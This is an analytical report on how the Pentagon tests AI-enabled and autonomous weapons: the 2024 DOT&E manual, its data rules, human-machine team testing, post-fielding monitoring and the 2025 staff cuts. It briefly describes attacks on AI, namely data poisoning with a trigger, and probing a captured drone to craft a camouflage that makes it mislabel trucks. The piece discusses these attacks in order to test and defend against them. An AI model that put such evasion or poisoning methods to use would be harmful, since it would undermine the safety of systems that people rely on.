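On a backup slide, Zacharias recommended treating the human-machine team as the system under test. For the scouting drone, this means scoring the platoon and the drone together. Suppose the software flags 90% of trucks, but a tired operator overlooks a third of the flags. The team then finds 60% of the trucks (0.9 × 2/3). Software that flags 96% would raise this only to 64%, while a clearer alert that cuts the operator's misses to one in ten would raise it to 81%. Testers who measured only the software might recommend improving it instead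 of the alert.

Zacharias's long-standing advice on joint training and operating concepts would help such a test reflect how people use the machine. But including a person doesn't guarantee sound judgement. The Department of Defense's September guidebook gives the example of missile defence, where an operator may have so little time that he trusts the machine either blindly or not at all.

Results from team tests are also harder to generalise. Crews differ, and a crew that does well at finding trucks may do badly at guarding a convoy. Zacharias showed a framework meant to reveal whether a team was effective in general, not just during the task testers observed. The problem was still open four years later. According to the September guidebook, measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature", and current assessments rely on single-use test cases.

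### From the 2021 plans to practice

In July 2021, Zacharias expected DOT&E to receive a growing number of test plans involving partial autonomy. The office was drafting its interim guidelines and working with several Pentagon groups on policy, technology, testbeds and staff, and he asked the workshop's participants for help. He ended by saying that the office had to carry out the recommendations well to get ahead of the expected problems. This is good evidence that DOT&E was preparing for autonomy, but it doesn't show that the office had applied any of the methods. Its manual on the subject came more than three years later.

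By September 2025 the Pentagon's guidebooks included nearly all the methods Zacharias recommended. He can't take sole credit for that. According to the Pentagon web page *Autonomous Systems*, the developmental-test office sponsored its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and held others in 2019 and 2022. His reading list included workshop reports from 2016 and 2018.

A method's inclusion in a guidebook is also weak evidence that anyone uses it. The Department of Defense left case studies of land, sea, air and space systems and a guide to test ranges for a later edition. In March 2025, CNAS was still recommending early and continuing contact between program offices, testers and operators. Runtime assurance has the clearest record in service because engineers have already added automatic ground collision avoidance to existing aircraft, although that system enforces an unusually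 simple limit.

The AIAA paper, dated June 2025, can't serve as independent support for Zacharias's views, because it lists him as one of the task force's eight contributing members and as head of the AIAA research domain that oversaw the work. It doesn't identify who wrote which passage. The paper is more favourable to monitors than his slides were. The task force also wanted engineers to consider something the slides left out, the "return on assurance", meaning how much confidence each procedure provides for its cost. Sometimes an operating limit is the better choice. Forbidding the drone to land within 50 metres of people might improve safety more than another 10,000 simulated landings, and cost less.

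The 2021 recommendations have no such ranking, and a program with limited money would need one. But a program in a hurry could use the same reasoning to skip tests it needs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the launch of the CNAS report that pressure to field AI before America's rivals could lead to inadequate testing. Troops would then discover in battle that their systems didn't work as intended.

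## DOT&E's 2024 manual for testing AI and its capacity to apply it

### From interim guidelines to a manual

It is unclear what became of the interim guidelines that DOT&E was drafting in July 2021. Over the next three years the office sponsored research, consulted other test organisations and then issued a binding manual.

Virginia Tech's National Security Institute led one of the research projects. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's September 2023 report on it lists Werner, the chief scientist, and the head of DOT&E's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies among the sponsors. Another report from the center, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), covers a guide to best practice in testing AI, electronic warfare systems that use AI, and ways to test whether an optical sensor works in real-world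 conditions. In August 2023, DOT&E held a workshop on testing AI and autonomy with the Pentagon's AI and developmental-test offices, among others. DOT&E dates the workshop's report to November.

Kristen Alexander, the office's AI officer, warned in her October 2023 slides, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, that the services might field AI before testers knew how to test it adequately. She wanted research to determine how much testing is enough and how to test systems that change, possibly in real time.

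*DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) took effect nearly fourteen months later, on 9 December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route, including missile defence and highly secret programs. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what programs must do, unlike the developmental-test guidebooks.

### Which data the testers keep to themselves

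The manual divides a model's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Both sides use it to measure the trained model consistently | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers use it to judge performance on new cases | Testers, but not developers |

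Developers who see the independent test dataset could tune the model to it, so it must share no item with the other three datasets. It must also represent real operations and mix familiar examples with unfamiliar ones. A "trusted agent" chosen with the testers helps build and maintain the test data. The manual's instructions to testers are a little confusing, because one paragraph calls for sharing the test dataset and a later one calls for withholding "the test datasets", presumably the independent ones.

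This example, like the others in this section, is not from the manual. Suppose testers show the scouting drone's image classifier 1,200 new pictures of vehicles. In 1,000 of them the vehicles are on open roads in summer, as in the training data, and the classifier gets 950 right. The other 200 show vehicles under snow or camouflage nets, and it gets 140 right. Its overall score is 91% (1,090 of 1,200), but it scores only 70% on the unfamiliar pictures. The overall score also depends on how many of the vehicles look unfamiliar. If half the vehicles a platoon meets in winter do, accuracy would drop to 82.5%.

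The manual requires testers to give a rationale for the system's performance across the full range of operating conditions, and they could hardly base one on the 91% alone. But the manual doesn't specify the share of unfamiliar examples or explicitly require separate scores for them.

Accuracy can also mislead when the target is rare, so it helps that test plans must include precision and recall as well. For the drone, precision is the share of its truck alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real trucks it finds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are trucks, and the drone flags 120 vehicles, 90 of which are trucks. Its precision is 75%, its recall 90% and its accuracy 96%. A drone that flagged nothing would still be 90% accurate, because 900 of the vehicles are not trucks.

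Testers must also define criteria for whether the test itself is adequate. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features that occur in the field. A dataset can include both snow and darkness but no snowy nights. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather and two of light make 24 combinations, so testers with pictures of 18 would have covered 75%. The manual sets no minimum for such measures. A simple count also gives a desert snowstorm the same weight as rain in a forest.

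### Testing the whole system, attacking it and watching it afterwards

Testers must test the model inside the complete system, but testing it by itself is optional. They have to consider what happens when engineers compress a model or convert it for other hardware. A classifier small enough for the drone's processor may miss trucks that the laboratory version found. If a system contains several models, testers must consider each one as well as their combined results.

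They must also evaluate the human-machine team. For the drone, that means finding out whether soldiers can use the controls, predict what the drone will do, and notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

The manual places attacks on AI under live fire testing, which must include poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. An enemy might interrogate a captured drone by showing it thousands of pictures and recording how it labels them, then design a paint pattern that makes the drone label trucks as cars. The glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is odd in a list of attacks. Security researchers usually use the term for stealing a model or its training data. Testing on a secret dataset won't expose poisoning unless some of its pictures happen to contain the trigger, such as the yellow mark in the earlier example.

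The program manager must set criteria that trigger new operational or live fire tests after fielding. The test plan must include a way to monitor changes in the system or its surroundings, and testers must enable timely detection of data drift, in which the inputs begin to differ from those the developers used. For example, a classifier might have low confidence on 5% of vehicles in summer, and the program might have committed to a retest if that figure passes 10%. If the first snow raises it to 20%, the testers must test the classifier again. This check takes little work because nobody has to find out what each vehicle really was, but it won't catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

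Because each program writes its own criteria, two programs could treat the same change differently. DOT&E and the National Academies committee had agreed by 2023 that every substantive update to the most critical systems needs an operational test, but the manual contains no rule that firm. It requires testers to support automatic alerts and ways to switch a system off or return it to an earlier version, but it doesn't explicitly require testing those monitors, a problem Zacharias described as "homunculi all the way up".

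### The kinds of AI it excludes

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "car". It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It also excludes "other advanced types of AI". DOT&E planned to extend the manual once test procedures for these excluded types had matured.

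The manual leaves out some of the systems that worried Zacharias most, though the omission is understandable because nobody knew how to run the tests they would need. Its procedures wouldn't apply to a drone that learned to search a valley by trial and error, or to most agents that run on language models. Both would still need operational tests under the Pentagon's general instruction, but without AI-specific rules. The exclusion isn't entirely consistent, since the manual requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

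The military already uses generative AI. The Maven targeting system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war on Iran (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", June 2026). In September, the Air Force's Personnel Center announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the military's GenAI.mil service.

DOT&E had not revised the manual by July 2026. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), showed the December 2024 version with no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* also dates the general instruction to December 2024.

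### The manual and Zacharias's recommendations

| What Zacharias recommended in 2021 | What the 2024 manual does |
|---|---|
| Use simulation and automated testing everywhere | Adopts it, with automation "to the maximum extent possible" |
| Curate training data and protect them from poisoning | Adopts it, with records of where data come from and tests for poisoning |
| Test for cyberattacks and attacks on AI | Adopts it as part of live fire testing |
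| Treat the human-machine team as the system under test | Adopts it |
| Treat testing as one life cycle | Adopts most of it: testers use earlier results, and testing continues after fielding |
| Develop statistical methods for systems that change | Weakens it: asks for rigorous statistics but gives no method |
| Account for emergent behaviour across systems | Weakens it: testers must document such behaviour, but the definition refers to parts of one system |
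| Build in instruments that record how the machine "thinks" | Weakens it: testers assess how well people can interpret decisions, but developers need not add instruments |
| Add formal assurance arguments to subjective risk assessments | Weakens it: testers seek access to assurance documents, but nobody has to write an assurance case |
| Build systems from modules within common frameworks | Omits it |
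| Develop operating concepts alongside the technology, and train people and machines together before tests | Omits it |

The lack of an assurance case is probably the most important of these differences. A program could supply a proof about the altitude monitor, 20,000 simulated landings and a trial with soldiers without having to explain how together they show that the drone is safe to use near a platoon. Programs must give a rationale for performance across all operating conditions, which covers part of this, but they don't have to break a safety claim into smaller ones or answer objections to it.

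Some of the omissions are easier to defend. A test office is poorly placed to dictate a weapon's architecture, although Zacharias did want testers to influence design. The manual gives them some influence through contracts, where they can seek access to models, training data and assurance documents before a company has reason to refuse. The manual is also much more specific about data than his slides, which didn't mention keeping a test set from the developers.

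The overlap doesn't show that Zacharias influenced the manual. He had left by then, and many of his recommendations were common among testers. Both documents also drew on the same Pentagon policies. The manual requires programs to follow the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, and Zacharias had quoted the same principles on one of his slides.

### DOT&E after the 2025 cuts

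On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or that the law didn't require. He limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests.

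The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, a defence official said the office had 94 people before the cuts, 82 of them civilians. The civilian counts may differ because they use different dates or definitions. By January 2026 the number of authorised posts had risen to 45, according to GAO.

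The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, while DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight. But authorised civilian posts fell faster, so the number of programs per post rose from about two (265/126) to nearly six (173/30), and was still almost four with 45 posts. This is only a rough measure of workload, since some posts are administrative and the count leaves out military staff. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

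A program that leaves the list must still follow the manual, but DOT&E no longer reviews its test plans or its requests for exceptions. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to prototype and field equipment quickly. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live fire tests.

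Hegseth's order also ended contractor support, including work by IDA, which manages the central store of test data. DOT&E's staff lost access to the data for about two months. Testers need old results to check whether an updated drone still behaves like the previous version.

The Pentagon said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. That is about four-fifths of the office's annual cost, which CBS News put at roughly $377 million. A spokesman said the change would return DOT&E to its role as an oversight body and show the services more trust. This argument has some merit, because the services' own test agencies run the tests and a smaller DOT&E doesn't cancel any of them. In November 2025 Hegseth said he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational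 risk".

Critics reply that Congress created the office because the services were tempted to go easy on their own weapons. In a letter of 12 August 2026 published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Democratic members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had also ordered a report on the cuts' effects, which DOT&E had not submitted by May. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the cuts might even slow programs down, which seems plausible if fewer people are left to review plans. GAO found a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case.

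### Evidence on AI testing in particular

There is no direct public evidence of how the cuts have affected AI testing. GAO's summary and staffing figures don't separate AI-enabled systems from other programs, and no public source identifies a weapon that has completed an operational test under the manual. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was worried about whether the Pentagon would still be able to test AI and autonomy properly in the future. Part of the problem predates the cuts. About two months before them, Shanahan gave his view that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

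The closest thing to evidence is that DOT&E abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies in the reorganisation, according to Military Times. The directorate had helped sponsor the Virginia Tech project. Its staff may have taken some of that work elsewhere in the office, but the excluded kinds of AI still need test procedures, and the directorate was an obvious place to develop them. GAO also heard of gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, one of the four areas Alexander had chosen for trying out AI test methods.

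Outsiders now have more trouble checking for themselves. DOT&E kept publishing after the cuts, releasing its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026. But on 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon called this a security measure. POGO found the files still on the website on 17 August and posted copies. It argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes lawmakers' demands for an explanation. The current oversight list was already behind a military login on 2 July, so the public can't readily see which AI programs DOT&E is watching.

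Demand for such tests is likely to grow. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.
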